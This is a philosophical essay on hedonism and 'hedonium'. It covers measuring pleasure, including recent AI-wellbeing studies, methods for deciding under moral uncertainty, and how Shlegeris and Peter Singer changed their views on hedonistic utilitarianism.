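Temperature is an encouraging example for hedonists. Physicists found a single quantity that a thermometer can measure, though sensations alone might have suggested that heat was a vague bundle of things. A metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one from the same drawer, and lukewarm water feels hot to a cold hand. If valence is like temperature, the engineer can measure pleasure, and hedonism keeps its simplicity. But people once expected to find a simple force behind life too, and there wasn't one, so hedonists need to say what the quantity is.

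*Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (2026) proposes a definite quantity. It describes a living system with a single number, its scale, and identifies valence with how fast signals from inside the body change that number. This would explain why people don't feel most damage to the brain itself, because losing brain tissue lowers the scale directly rather than through the senses that monitor the body. It would count against the hypothesis if damage hurt without any internal signal, or if a pain persisted while its signals stayed constant.

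If this is right, hedonium can't be in the "constant state of supreme bliss" that LessWrong's wiki describes, because unchanging signals would produce no feeling. Its designers would have to keep the signals changing. The hypothesis also requires a self-sustaining subject, which might rule out a computer that relies on others for power and repairs. "Self-sustaining" is somewhat vague, so the life-lovers' problem could return.

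The hypothesis would be false if negative valence felt good to some being, but nobody could identify that being if it behaved and talked exactly like everybody else.

### Napoleon and the accidental brain

Suppose that hedonium is a computer program. Muehlhauser describes a very short program that keeps adding 1 to a variable named my_pain and displaying the total. A second program does the same with a variable named my_pleasure. He cares about neither. The names help human readers, but the computer does the same thing in both cases, apart from the words it displays.

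The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2015), in *Hedonium's semantic problem*, uses a similar program to argue against simple kinds of hedonium. He imagines filling the universe with copies of a program that keeps a happiness counter at its maximum and repeats "I have ultimate happiness!" The label can't be what makes a mind happy, because then English speakers could turn this paradise into a hell by swapping the meanings of "happiness" and "suffering", without any change to the machines.

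To explain what a symbol needs to mean something, he describes several minds that all have the thoughts Napoleon had at Waterloo. One is the real Napoleon, and others are artificial, including one in a virtual reality. The last is a Boltzmann brain, which forms by chance from randomly moving particles and soon falls apart. The philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is never enough for understanding, so he would distinguish the organic Napoleon from all the artificial ones.

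Armstrong separates the Boltzmann brain from the other minds, which can predict what the enemy will do and find out whether they were right, even if the enemy consists of simulated soldiers. The Boltzmann brain's thoughts correspond to nothing around it, so if Napoleon had never lived, an observer might have no idea what the brain was thinking about.

He believes that bare hedonium has the same defect. If its bliss includes the memory of an earlier happy day, the program has to store events, retrieve them and use them, not just have a part labelled "memory". An observer should recognise that part as memory even if it were labelled "spatula". Expectation is harder still, because someone who expects something can be surprised. If every copy runs identically, its expectations always come true or never do, and he doubts that they are then expectations at all.

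A program that met these standards would have to act, learn and explore. Armstrong says he would probably not object to a universe full of such agents, made as happy as possible, but he isn't sure "hedonium" is a good name for them.

Memory and expectation are convenient examples for him because both are always about something. It is less clear that the pleasure of feeling warm must be about something too. On attitudinal accounts of pleasure, such as Heathwood's, it must be, because the person has to want the sensation they are having. On phenomenal accounts, only the feeling matters.

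The essay *Boltzmann Brains and Anthropic Reference Classes (Updated)* separates these questions. A person can have beliefs about Barack Obama, but a Boltzmann brain in an identical state would have none, because nothing connects it to Obama. Even so, each might be unable to tell from the inside which of the two it was. If that is possible, a mind could be wrong about everything, or have no beliefs about the world at all, and still feel bliss. To rule this out, Armstrong would have to show that a brain with no connection to the world feels nothing, which is a much stronger claim.

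One of his readers suggested filling the universe with human brains and constantly stimulating them to produce pleasure. These brains would presumably feel real pleasure while having hardly any life. He replied by asking whether brains that never used their memories were still human, and whether they had in effect already been lobotomised if a lobotomy would make no difference to them. This may show that the brains would no longer be people, but advocates of hedonium don't need it to be a person.

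Another reader pointed out that scientific theories of consciousness tend to focus on whether information is available throughout a mind, and rarely on whether the mind understands the world. An animal might be as happy as any human. This reader thought that if Armstrong is right, he has only shown a limit to how densely anyone can pack pleasure into the universe.

This seems the fairest conclusion, and the limit might be important for a button that converts only people. The earlier rough estimate was that a device using a human body's 100 watts could produce 60 times as much pleasure as a person does. If 99% of that energy were used to simulate a world for the mind to live in, the figure would fall to 60 × 0.01 = 0.6, and leaving people as they were would produce more pleasure. Efficiency would matter less to someone with a hundred billion spare galaxies to convert.

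### What is one unit of pleasure?

Enjoying a joke doesn't feel much like enjoying a hot bath, yet people can often say which they enjoyed more. In *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, the philosopher Ole Martin Moen explains this by arguing that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension along which experiences vary. Loudness is a similar dimension, since a violin and a drill sound nothing alike but either can be louder than the other.

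A dimension lets hedonists rank experiences, but they also need to add them up. Suppose the same energy could produce ten warm baths or one hour of ecstasy, and everybody agrees that the ecstasy is more pleasant than any one bath. If a bath scores 2 and the ecstasy scores 8, the baths contain more pleasure in total, 20 to 8. If the ecstasy scores 50, it contains more than the baths' 20. Both sets of scores fit the ranking, but they imply different answers about which experiences hedonium should consist of.

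Knutsson raises this kind of objection to Shulman's claim that hedonium and dolorium would be equally efficient. He asks whether it takes more energy to produce a "fearon", a unit of fear, or a "pridon", a unit of pride. Nobody can answer, because nobody knows what either unit is. He doubts that better instruments alone would solve the problem, since pleasure and pain may not come in quantities that anyone can add and subtract.

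One well-known proposal defines a unit as the smallest difference in pleasure that a person can notice. Experimenters could perhaps ask people to report such differences, but it is hard to say what would count as one in a fish, let alone in a future computer. Another problem is that a machine that could tell apart a thousand shades of mild contentment would contain more units than a woman who could tell apart only twenty steps between boredom and ecstasy. The machine would seem to have cheated, as Knutsson says of a similar machine for pain.

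Shulman conceded that measuring pleasure and pain involves definitions and moral assumptions, since some people build a moral weighting into the unit. He still thought the two looked symmetrical, judging by data such as people's choices and the number of neurons involved. Knutsson answers that nobody can count the neurons needed for a unit of pleasure without first knowing what the unit is. He also doesn't see how the choices humans and animals make now would show that H equals D for machines that don't exist.

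Choices are, in any case, ambiguous evidence of how intense pleasures and pains are. Suppose Ana would accept a day-long headache in return for ten days as happy as her wedding day, but not for nine. She might believe that a day of headache and her wedding day are equally intense, and give pain ten times as much weight. Or someone could define a pleasure and a pain as equally intense when they exactly make up for each other. Her headache is then ten times as intense as her wedding day, and she gives pain no extra weight.

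The first description treats equal intensity as something to measure, and the second treats it as a moral judgement. The second is easier to apply, but it makes suffering-focused views impossible to state. Nobody could give a unit of pain more weight than a unit of pleasure, because the weight would already be part of the unit. The first allows people to disagree about that weight, but it requires a way to measure intensity that doesn't depend on how much pain anyone would accept for a given amount of pleasure.

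Energy may not provide a definite quantity of pleasure, because people who agree on what a joule is can still disagree about how much pleasure it can produce. Shulman suggested distinguishing traditional utilitarians from those who give more weight to pain by asking how much hedonium they would want in return for some dolorium. Knutsson objects that this mixes up two disagreements. Someone who demands ten joules' worth of hedonium for one joule's worth of dolorium may think that pain matters more, or that machines can produce pain more efficiently than pleasure.

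He is right that the test can't separate the two. Someone deciding whether to help a civilisation spread through the galaxy may not need to, because only the combined rate of exchange affects the decision. But that rate includes a moral judgement, so it can't support the claim that pleasure and pain are equally intense as a matter of fact.

The scale of pleasure and pain may not extend equally far in both directions. The Center for Reducing Suffering describes a view on which people are mainly trying to get rid of needs and cravings. On that view, there may be no pleasures beyond perfect contentment. Some followers of the ancient philosopher Epicurus also held that pleasure reaches its limit when there is no pain at all. If so, hedonium might be no better than the state of a person who lacked nothing. Most people who remember falling in love will probably find this hard to believe, but we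 can't dismiss it just by assuming that the scale is symmetrical.

### Measuring valence in AI systems

Much of the recent work on measuring valence uses language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times and change its internal states directly, which they can't do with people.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) reports one of the largest of these studies, which covered 56 models according to Gioino (2026) in *Fortune*. It measured "functional wellbeing", meaning behaviour that would be a sign of good or bad welfare in a being that clearly mattered morally. According to the center's *ML Safety Newsletter 20*, the methods included having models rate feelings such as happiness and calmness from 1 to 7 and working out positive or negative values for past and possible future experiences.

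The different measures agreed more closely in larger models. *AI Wellbeing* also found a zero point between good and bad experiences, and reported that models tried to end the bad ones when they could. An earlier study, *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), generally found strong correlations between what models said they preferred and what they did.

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) cites an experiment by Berg and Kaiser that comes closer to measuring a quantity. They added valence only to a model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer. The model's later choices shifted in proportion to the amount they added.

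These results are decent evidence that some models have a single internal scale that guides their choices, because when several tests agree, they are probably all measuring the same thing. The zero point is useful too, since a hedonist needs to know where pleasure stops and pain begins. If larger models had given unrelated answers to each test, the idea that valence is one simple quantity would have been less plausible.

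The results don't provide a unit for comparing pleasure across minds. If engineers doubled every reward an AI system received in training, the same behaviour would still be best, so its choices wouldn't show whether it now felt everything twice as strongly. Ratings have the same limitation, because two models or two people that both answer 7 may not be equally happy.

They also don't show that the models feel anything, and the Center for AI Safety doesn't claim that they do. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) asks how researchers could rule out that a model without feelings had learned from its training data to respond as if it had them. It also points out that testing for negative valence might cause real suffering. In *The "talker–feeler gap"* (2026), the economist david_reinstein adds that even if an AI system is conscious, the part that answers questions may not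 know what makes the conscious part happy. The difficulty would be greater for hedonium, because Bostrom's version has no language and could not answer questions.

The Center for AI Safety also trained inputs, which it calls euphorics, that raise a model's functional wellbeing without making it less capable. These are perhaps the closest anyone has come to designing hedonium. But a euphoric raises the wellbeing score whether or not the model feels any pleasure. An engineer who used the same method to convert humanity into hedonium could get a perfect score from matter that felt nothing, so the measure has to be right first.

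## How to choose when unsure which moral theory is right

Ana might study every argument about the button and still not know whether hedonism or pluralism is correct. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, to distinguish it from doubt about facts, such as whether the button works. An engineer can test a measure of pleasure against new evidence, but no experiment will show whether pleasure is the only thing good in itself.

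Few people have good grounds for feeling sure which moral theory is right. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) cites research in which people who said they were 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time. Nobody can check moral beliefs in the same way, but it would be surprising if people judged their own reliability better in ethics than in everything else.

### One theory or several

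Shlegeris used to look for the best theory of ethics and act on it. He scored each theory by multiplying its simplicity by how well it fitted his intuitions. He now mixes all the theories that appeal to him. He compares the two approaches to two ways of reasoning in statistics.

Suppose a doctor thinks a child's rash is 40% likely to be an allergy, 35% likely to be measles and 25% likely to be scarlet fever. If she considers only the most likely explanation, she treats the rash as an allergy and sends the child back to school. If she weights all three explanations by their probability, she sees a 60% chance that the child is contagious and keeps him at home. Statisticians call the first method maximum a posteriori estimation and the second fully Bayesian inference.

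Ana can make the doctor's mistake with moral theories. Suppose she thinks hedonism is 40% likely to be true and pluralism 60%. She notices that pluralists disagree about which goods to count, so she divides the 60% equally among three versions of pluralism, giving each 20%. Hedonism is now the single theory she thinks most likely, so she presses the button, although she still thinks it 60% likely that pressing is wrong. If she then remembers that hedonists disagree about what pleasure is, and splits hedonism equally in two, she has five theories tied at 20%. MacAskill and colleagues consider this fatal to the rule they call My Favourite Theory, because its advice depends on how finely a person divides theories.

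Ana could avoid the problem by choosing whichever act is most likely to be right, a rule known as My Favourite Option. She would then refuse, because refusing is 60% likely to be right however she divides the theories. But the rule ignores how much is at stake, so someone following it would accept a 40% chance of a catastrophe to avoid a 60% chance of a small wrong.

Shlegeris's comparison works well for someone who thinks that one moral theory is true but doesn't know which, and less well for someone whose values are themselves a mixture. The doctor thinks there is a 40% chance that the child has an allergy, and she expects a blood test to settle the matter. Someone with mixed values isn't waiting to find out which of them he really holds, just as a man can love both the sea and the mountains without wondering which he really loves.

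Being unsure whether only pleasure matters is different from valuing pleasure among other things, even when both lead to the same calculation. If Ana has 10% credence in hedonism and a new argument convinces her completely, she can press the button without regret. If pleasure instead makes up 10% of what she cares about, pressing will destroy most of the rest whatever she learns. In that second case, though, she can decide for herself how much pleasure would make up for a lost friendship, because the values are all hers. When she is unsure between theories, she has to compare a number from hedonism with a number from pluralism, and neither theory includes a method for doing that.

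The doctor doesn't have this problem, because all three diagnoses bear on the same question of whether the child will infect others. The comparison with statistics is therefore a good reason to consider more than one moral theory, but it doesn't give us a unit for averaging them.

### Multiplying the stakes by the credence

MacAskill and colleagues think people should treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts whenever they can compare the stakes. They describe Charlie, who is confident but not certain that hedonism is true, and who can enter an experience machine that would make his life only slightly more pleasant. He would gain a little if hedonism is true, but lose all real friendship and achievement if it is false. Entering the machine looks reckless, even if hedonism is true.

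Their rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for an act. To apply it to the button, Ana multiplies the value of pressing on each theory by her credence in that theory, and adds the results. Let refusing count as 0. Suppose she has 10% credence in hedonism, on which pressing is worth +1,000, and 90% credence in pluralism, on which it is worth −100:

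(0.1 × 1,000) + (0.9 × −100) = 100 − 90 = +10

She presses the button, although she is 90% sure that it would be wrong. The rule looked cautious in Charlie's case because he had so little to gain if hedonism was true. The same rule favors gambling here because creating hedonium would do a great deal of good by hedonism's standard.

The answer depends on what the numbers mean. Ana may have taken the 1,000 from a calculation in units of pleasure and the 100 from a rough feeling about the value of civilisation. Suppose she instead rescales both theories so that the worst option on each scores −1 and the best scores +1. Pressing now scores +1 on hedonism and −1 on pluralism:

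(0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × −1) = −0.8

Refusing scores +0.8, so she refuses. Her beliefs about ethics are the same in both calculations, and only the scale has changed.

### Comparing the stakes across theories

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed this kind of rescaling to treat theories fairly, much as an election gives every voter one vote however strongly they feel. But when there are only two options, it makes Ana follow whichever side she thinks is more likely to be right. The sum would still be −0.8 if hedonium were worth a billion units, or if pluralists thought the loss of humanity was only slightly bad.

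Rescaling also gives black-and-white theories too much weight when people apply it to every choice anyone could face. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who could lie to a murderer to save her family. She has 1% credence in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong, and 99% in a utilitarian theory whose worst outcome is ten billion people living in agony. If the two theories' scales have the same length, a single lie counts as heavily as that outcome, so Sophie should tell the truth and let her family die.

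To avoid this, they suggest giving all theories the same variance, which is the average squared distance of the options' scores from their mean. A theory that puts every option at one extreme or the other then gets a shorter scale. With only two options, as in Ana's case, the result is the same as Lockhart's. Across all possible choices, equal variance probably counts even more heavily against the party guest's button, because eight billion bodies' worth of hedonium is a small gain to a hedonist who compares it with galaxies' worth, while the end of all friendship and knowledge is close to the worst thing a pluralist can imagine.

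All this applies to theories that nobody can compare. MacAskill and colleagues think people can often compare theories. Their example is someone who comes to believe that animals matter as much as humans. This person may have decided that animals matter far more than most people suppose, or that humans matter far less. The stakes are different in these two theories, even though both treat animals and humans equally.

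Hedonism also has two versions of this kind. Suppose Ana is a pluralist who values her and Ben's pleasure at 60 and their book and friendship at 500. She thinks the value of bare pleasure levels off, so the 1,000 units of pleasure in their hedonium would be worth only 460, and pressing scores 460 − 560 = −100. On one version of hedonism, the book and the friendship were worthless all along, so pressing scores 1,000 − 60 = +940. On the other, their lives really are worth 560, and pleasure is the source of all this value. Each unit of pleasure is worth 560 ÷ 60, or about 9.3, so pressing scores roughly 9,330 − 560 = +8,770.

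| Ana's credence in hedonism | If friendship is worth less than she thought | If pleasure is worth more than she thought |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +4 | +787 |
| 5% | −48 | +344 |

At 5%, she should refuse on one version and press on the other, though both versions rank every outcome identically. MacAskill and colleagues say she should use intuitions and arguments to divide her credence between the versions, as she would between any two theories. This is coherent, but she would have to know whether hedonism lowers the value of friendship or raises the value of pleasure, which few hedonists have had a reason to consider.

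### When the largest number wins

The sum of +10 is positive only because of hedonism, which Ana thinks is probably false. With bigger numbers, hedonism could decide the matter even if she were almost certain it was false, a result critics call fanaticism. If she has one-in-a-million credence in hedonism and pressing would produce 200 million units, hedonism adds 200 to the sum and pluralism subtracts only about 100.

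Hedonistic total utilitarianism is especially likely to win in this way, because on that theory value keeps rising with every bit of matter converted. A pluralist theory that puts a ceiling on value can never match it. But other theories can also produce huge numbers. Someone who thinks humanity could fill the galaxies with friendship and art should put the loss from pressing far above 100. If that loss were 100,000, Ana would refuse even with 60% credence in hedonism, since 600 − 40,000 = −39,400. Under both My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option, she would press.

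Infinite values cause a worse problem, because someone who believes in an absolute ban on killing might call pressing the button infinitely wrong. If Ana gives that view any credence, however small, it outweighs every finite gain. But she should presumably also have some tiny credence in a theory on which refusing is infinitely wrong. The sum then contains both plus and minus infinity, so it is undefined. MacAskill and colleagues admit that this would stop the rule from ever recommending anything.

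Their main reply is that uncertainty about facts causes the same trouble, since nobody can rule out an infinitely good heaven that admits only churchgoers. They know of no wholly satisfactory solution to either problem. This reply fairly defends treating the two kinds of uncertainty alike, but it doesn't help Ana much, because the hedonium button offers a one-in-a-million chance of an enormous prize, and ordinary decisions rarely depend on such a chance.

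They also suggest that absolute bans may only rank acts, without measuring how much better one is than another. For theories that only rank options, they recommend the Borda rule, a voting method. An option's score on each theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it, and Ana weights each score by her credence in that theory.

Suppose she could press, refuse, or use a button that converts only volunteers, and that she is unsure between three theories.

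| Theory | Credence | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 40% | Press | Volunteers only | Refuse |
| Pluralism that respects choices | 35% | Volunteers only | Refuse | Press |
| Pluralism that opposes all conversion | 25% | Refuse | Volunteers only | Press |

Under the Borda rule, pressing scores (0.4 × 2) − (0.6 × 2) = −0.4, refusing scores −0.3, and converting only volunteers scores +0.7. Under both My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option, Ana would press, because pressing has the best chance of being the top choice, at 40%. The Borda rule also counts the 60% chance that pressing is the worst choice.

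Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that methods that avoid comparing stakes can lead a person to make a series of choices that is worse, on every theory the person finds at all plausible, than making the opposite choice each time. He applies this argument to My Favourite Theory, My Favourite Option, the Borda rule and equal variance. The button is a single choice, so the objection doesn't directly affect Ana's decision, but it makes these methods less attractive as general rules.

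### A parliament in one person's head

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, proposed imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to a person's credence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote, and the person follows the result. Someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism might live selfishly but give part of their income to research on preventing human extinction, because the utilitarian delegates care enough about extinction to give up their influence over everything else in exchange.

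Under ordinary majority voting, the egoists could ignore the other delegates. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that the parliament will choose by lottery, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Unknown to them, the option with the most votes always wins. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, tentatively prefer to hold a real lottery.

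The difference matters in Ana's case because, with 10% credence in hedonism, she would have a 10% chance of converting humanity if every delegate voted for their favourite option in a real lottery. But the delegates can do better by bargaining. The lottery is worth 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 to the hedonists and 0.1 × −100 = −10 to the pluralists. A proposal to leave people alone and convert a lump of rock with a fifth of humanity's mass would be worth about 200 to the hedonists and 0 to the pluralists. Both sides should therefore vote for it, much as rival groups might trade to divide the universe between them.

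If the button is the only way to make hedonium, the hedonists have to accept something else or risk losing the vote. Delegates can normally give way on one vote in return for support on a later one. But if Ana pressed the button, there would be no later votes, because she would no longer exist to make decisions. The pluralists could therefore offer concessions on her future choices, but they could deliver them only if she refuses to press.

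Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop the parliament using bargaining theory, the mathematical study of how people reach agreements. The outcome of any negotiation depends heavily on what happens if talks fail. If failure means a lottery, the hedonists can hold out for a deal worth at least 100. If it means leaving the world as it is, they start from nothing and may have to settle for a single pebble. Choosing the fallback therefore raises some of the same problems as choosing a scale.

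The table shows the result of applying each method to the original choice between pressing and refusing. It assumes 10% credence in hedonism, under which pressing is worth +1,000, and 90% credence in pluralism, under which it is worth −100.

| Method | What Ana does |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Refuses |
| My Favourite Option | Refuses |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Presses |
| Rescaling from −1 to +1, or equal variance | Refuses |
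| Borda rule | Refuses |
| Parliament in which most votes win | Refuses |
| Parliament with a real lottery and no deal | Presses with a 10% chance |

The methods that rule out pressing the button are less cautious than they seem, because their verdict depends on Ana thinking pluralism is nine times as likely as hedonism. If she had 60% credence in hedonism instead, all of them would favor pressing it unless the delegates reached a deal.

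None of these methods gives Ben any influence. *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification* points out that a person's own doubts and other people's disagreement are studied in separate fields, although the two problems are closely related. If Ana is 99% sure of hedonism, Ben's pluralism gets one seat in a hundred in her imaginary parliament, even though he is one of the last two people alive. Her doubts can give her a reason to hold back, but they aren't a substitute for getting his consent.

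### Waiting for a better answer

Ana can also wait and press the button next year, but once she presses it she can never undo it. This makes waiting valuable even on the calculation by which she should press.

Suppose she could learn for certain which theory is true by studying longer. There is a 10% chance that she would find it was hedonism, press the button and gain 1,000, and a 90% chance that she would find it was pluralism, refuse and lose nothing. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, while pressing now has an expected value of 10. She should wait unless the delay would destroy more than nine-tenths of the hedonium's value.

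Real study would not give her certainty, but if it reached the right answer 90% of the time, whichever theory was true, waiting would still be worth 81. MacAskill and colleagues apply the same kind of calculation to a charitable foundation with $10 million to spend and 1% credence that cages matter morally for hens. On their figures, the foundation should be willing to spend up to 27% of its budget to learn the truth. But if philosophical argument were only 70% reliable, it would be worth nothing to the foundation, because no result would change how it spent the money.

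A whole society could wait in the same way. William MacAskill and Toby Ord have promoted a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and people debate what a good life and a good society would be. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill presents this as one example of viatopia, which he defines as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". He compares it to lost travellers climbing to higher ground, which is sensible even if they don't yet know where to go.

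MacAskill lists some things that would help almost anyone, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, and very low risks of catastrophe. A hedonist needs these too, because they make it easier to build hedonium later. He also wants society to keep many possible futures open and to help people reflect on their values. Pressing the button would close off every future but one. MacAskill wants to avoid this because past generations were confident about their utopias, many of which now look dreadful.

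A convinced hedonist can reply that delay does harm, because people go on suffering while they debate, and matter that could be in bliss feels nothing. If the aim is to convert galaxies, delay also puts some of them out of reach. Each year of delay reduces the limit of 16.6 billion light years by about one light year, so the reachable volume shrinks by about 3 parts in 16.6 billion. With roughly ten billion galaxies in reach, that means losing nearly two galaxies a year. At Häggström's figure of 10⁴⁵ happy beings per galaxy, a thousand years of reflection would mean nearly 2 × 10⁴⁸ fewer happy beings.

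But the gains from waiting are just as large. Suppose a century of research raised the chance of finding the right recipe for pleasure from 50% to 51%. On average, that would add one per cent of the galaxies, or 100 million, while the delay would lose about 180. Even someone certain of hedonism should choose to wait in that case. The reply about delay is strong only when there is almost nothing left to learn.

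The thought experiment comes close to this, because the presser knows that the hedonium works. For a hedonist who is 99% sure of the theory, pressing now is worth (0.99 × 1,000) − (0.01 × 100) = 989. Perfect information would raise this only to 990. If the hedonium would last a million years, this hedonist should wait at most about a thousand years. If reflection were right only nine times in ten, there would be no point in waiting, because even after a verdict for pluralism the hedonist would still be about 92% sure of hedonism and would press anyway.

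The reply is therefore consistent, but it requires confidence that is hard to justify given the research on overconfidence. Waiting to press the guest's button would also lose little, because the button converts only people and no galaxies are lost in the meantime.

Hedonists have a better reason to distrust a long reflection. The people reflecting would be the ones the button would convert, and almost none of them want to be converted. They might reject hedonism because it is false, or because they don't want to die. MacAskill hopes that society can organise its debates so that better arguments win over time. That will be especially difficult when everyone taking part has so much to lose.

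## How researchers changed their minds, and what that shows

No society has ever held a long reflection, but some people have changed their minds about hedonism after years of thinking about it. Shlegeris gave it up, while the philosopher Peter Singer, one of the best-known utilitarians alive, went back to it late in his career. If there is a truth about whether only pleasure is good, at least one of them has moved away from it.

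### Shlegeris and the party guest

The party guest's moral beliefs reminded Shlegeris of his own from two or three years earlier, when he had been a "bullet-biting hedonic utilitarian". This meant that he accepted the theory's unwelcome conclusions, such as that it would be right to press the button, instead of counting them as objections.

By 2019 he had come to care more about cooperation. He gave more weight to rules such as not killing people without their consent, and he saw himself as part of a community whose members should look for trades that benefit everyone. Learning about the unilateralist's curse had also made him wary of drastic acts. His values had become more complex too. He cared about beauty and felt "pretty terminally opposed to death", meaning that he opposed it for its own sake. He no longer expected anyone to write down a simple equation for pleasure and suffering and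 give it to an AI to maximise.

Each change gives him a reason to refuse the guest's button, but the two changes would lead to different choices in other cases. If he had become more cooperative but kept his old values, he might still want to turn distant galaxies into hedonium, and he would have no objection to converting people who volunteered. If only his values had changed, he might be willing to impose a beautiful world without death on people who didn't want it.

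He changed his mind partly because he stopped choosing a single best theory and began mixing several. He thinks he would have switched sooner if he had stated the old method clearly. He also remembers hearing, at about 12, that a jellyfish is a colony of different creatures. He wondered whether its several genomes gave it extra moral value, and whether people should count double because the mitochondria in their cells have their own DNA. He now finds both ideas silly and takes them as a sign that he was biased towards the kind of ethics he later gave up.

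The jellyfish story suggests that he liked counting things before he had any argument for hedonism. That makes his early confidence weaker evidence for hedonism, but it doesn't make hedonism false, since a view that suits someone's tastes can still be right.

Another cause was the time he spent, about a hundred hours, working with Muehlhauser on the philosophy of mind. He came to see consciousness as a fuzzy concept, so hedonism no longer seemed simple to him. He warned readers that he was still very confused about consciousness and that they shouldn't take his opinions on it too seriously.

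He had also changed his mind about whom to trust. He had been drawn to hedonism partly because he liked and trusted the people he associated with it. Tomasik in particular seemed extremely reasonable and very good at spotting problems that others missed, such as the suffering of wild animals, insects and computer programs. Shlegeris believed that moral progress usually moves society toward views Tomasik already held. Many other people who thought about the far future didn't seem worried about suffering on an enormous scale. They also seemed "terrified of dying", so he doubted they could judge fairly whether the future would be better without humanity. Then several of them told him they would happily die to stop other people dying, and he decided they were more altruistic than he had assumed.

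Shlegeris noted that Tomasik was not a hedonistic utilitarian. In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, Tomasik (2006, revised up to 2017) reports strong intuitions on both sides and concludes "I may side more with idealized-preference utilitarianism", which counts what people would want if they were better informed. Shlegeris had therefore relied partly on Tomasik's good judgement to support hedonistic utilitarianism, which Tomasik did not quite accept.

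He doesn't regret what he calls his "wild and reckless youth". He thinks his old intuitions led him to important problems more reliably than most people's ethical views would have, but he regrets not realising how confused about ethics he probably still was. He also admits that he was answering his own former reasons for hedonism and may not have done justice to the best ones. For instance, he doesn't address Rawlette's argument that people can feel the goodness of pleasure.

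Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, who works with him on AI safety, returned to some of these subjects in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* around the middle of 2025. Greenblatt explained that when the two of them say "utilitarian", they mean something much vaguer than philosophers do. They care about how much good or bad there is, and they add it up roughly linearly. Shlegeris described morality in passing as "essentially subjective".

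He also imagined a future in which people settle the stars while the humans who remain on Earth keep their factory farms. He said this would be fine from a utilitarian perspective, because the farms would be tiny compared with everything else, but he found it depressing. He still seems to judge outcomes by adding up the good and bad in them, but he also minds things that hardly affect the total.

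### Singer's return to hedonism

Singer moved the other way. He told Carroll, the physicist who hosts the podcast *Mindscape*, that he is "now a classic hedonist" after some years as a preference utilitarian. He dates the change to the early 2010s, when he was in his sixties. In 2014 he and the philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek published *The Point of View of the Universe*, which they describe as a defence of the approach of Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian.

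Singer's teacher R. M. Hare had argued that people who think ethically must imagine themselves in everyone else's position and take on everyone's preferences. But people often want things because they are badly informed or upset. A man may want to hit someone who has just insulted him, for example. Hare therefore counted only what people would want if they were calm, rational and fully informed.

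Sidgwick had seen a difficulty with this. We can't say what a rational person would want until we have said what there is reason to want. Sidgwick argued that there are reasons to think happiness is good in itself, and that the other things people want for their own sake are not good in themselves. Singer came to agree. He had also given up Hare's idea that moral judgements are a kind of command, and now thinks that any being able to reason could understand the reasons behind moral judgements.

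Sidgwick's argument works better against counting preferences than in favour of hedonism. A pluralist can accept that rational people want what there is reason to want, and add that there is reason to want friendship. To reach hedonism, Singer must also claim that happiness is the only thing there is reason to want.

According to Philosophize This!'s *The moral evolution of a philosopher*, Singer started out as a hedonist who thought that morality was based on feelings. He later became a preference utilitarian, then returned to hedonism in his sixties for new reasons. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that a person's later view is always better, because it would mean that both changes were improvements.

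Persson (1995), in *Peter Singer on why persons are irreplaceable*, discusses how Singer, during his years as a preference utilitarian, tried to explain why it is worse to replace people than to replace simpler creatures. Singer had once considered using two versions of utilitarianism. One would add up all the pleasure that anyone could create, and apply to creatures that can feel but aren't aware of themselves. The other would count only beings who exist already or will exist anyway, and apply to self-aware beings. He later dropped this idea and hoped that preference utilitarianism alone would separate the two groups.

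He might have hoped so because a mouse may have no wishes about next year, but Ana does, and killing her frustrates them even if somebody happier takes her place. Singer could no longer object to replacing her on these grounds once he went back to counting only feelings. He told Carroll that if the happiness of two people is good, the same happiness for four people is twice as good. He now accepts all the moral premises of the argument for pressing the button.

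Singer and Shlegeris probably differ most over how far to trust their own reactions. Shlegeris decided to give weight to every theory that appealed to him. Singer distrusts many moral intuitions because he thinks evolution or religion produced them. His favourite example comes from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who asked students about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it and come to no harm. Most of the students said this was wrong but couldn't explain why. Singer thinks they were feeling an inherited disgust that once kept people from having unhealthy children. Someone who explains away such reactions can explain away horror at hedonium too.

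The podcaster Joseph Walker, in *Peter Singer — Moral Truths and Moral Secrets*, suggested that the same kind of argument might undermine Singer's belief in impartial concern for everyone. Walker thinks this ideal may have spread because it helps people cooperate globally. Singer replied that selection requires some competitors to die out, and no rival humanities have. He also cited the wars in Ukraine and Sudan as signs that impartiality has hardly taken hold.

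Singer's reply is about selection between whole planets, but he agrees that selection also happens between groups, though less often. Societies that traded fairly with strangers may well have outlasted some that didn't. In any case, his argument would at most remove a reason for selfishness, and would not show that pleasure is the only thing an impartial person should want for everyone.

Carroll, his interviewer, had moved in a different direction. He said he used to be a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their results, and was "sort of backsliding a little bit". He has grown more sympathetic to virtue ethics, which focuses on good character, though he finds it frustratingly vague.

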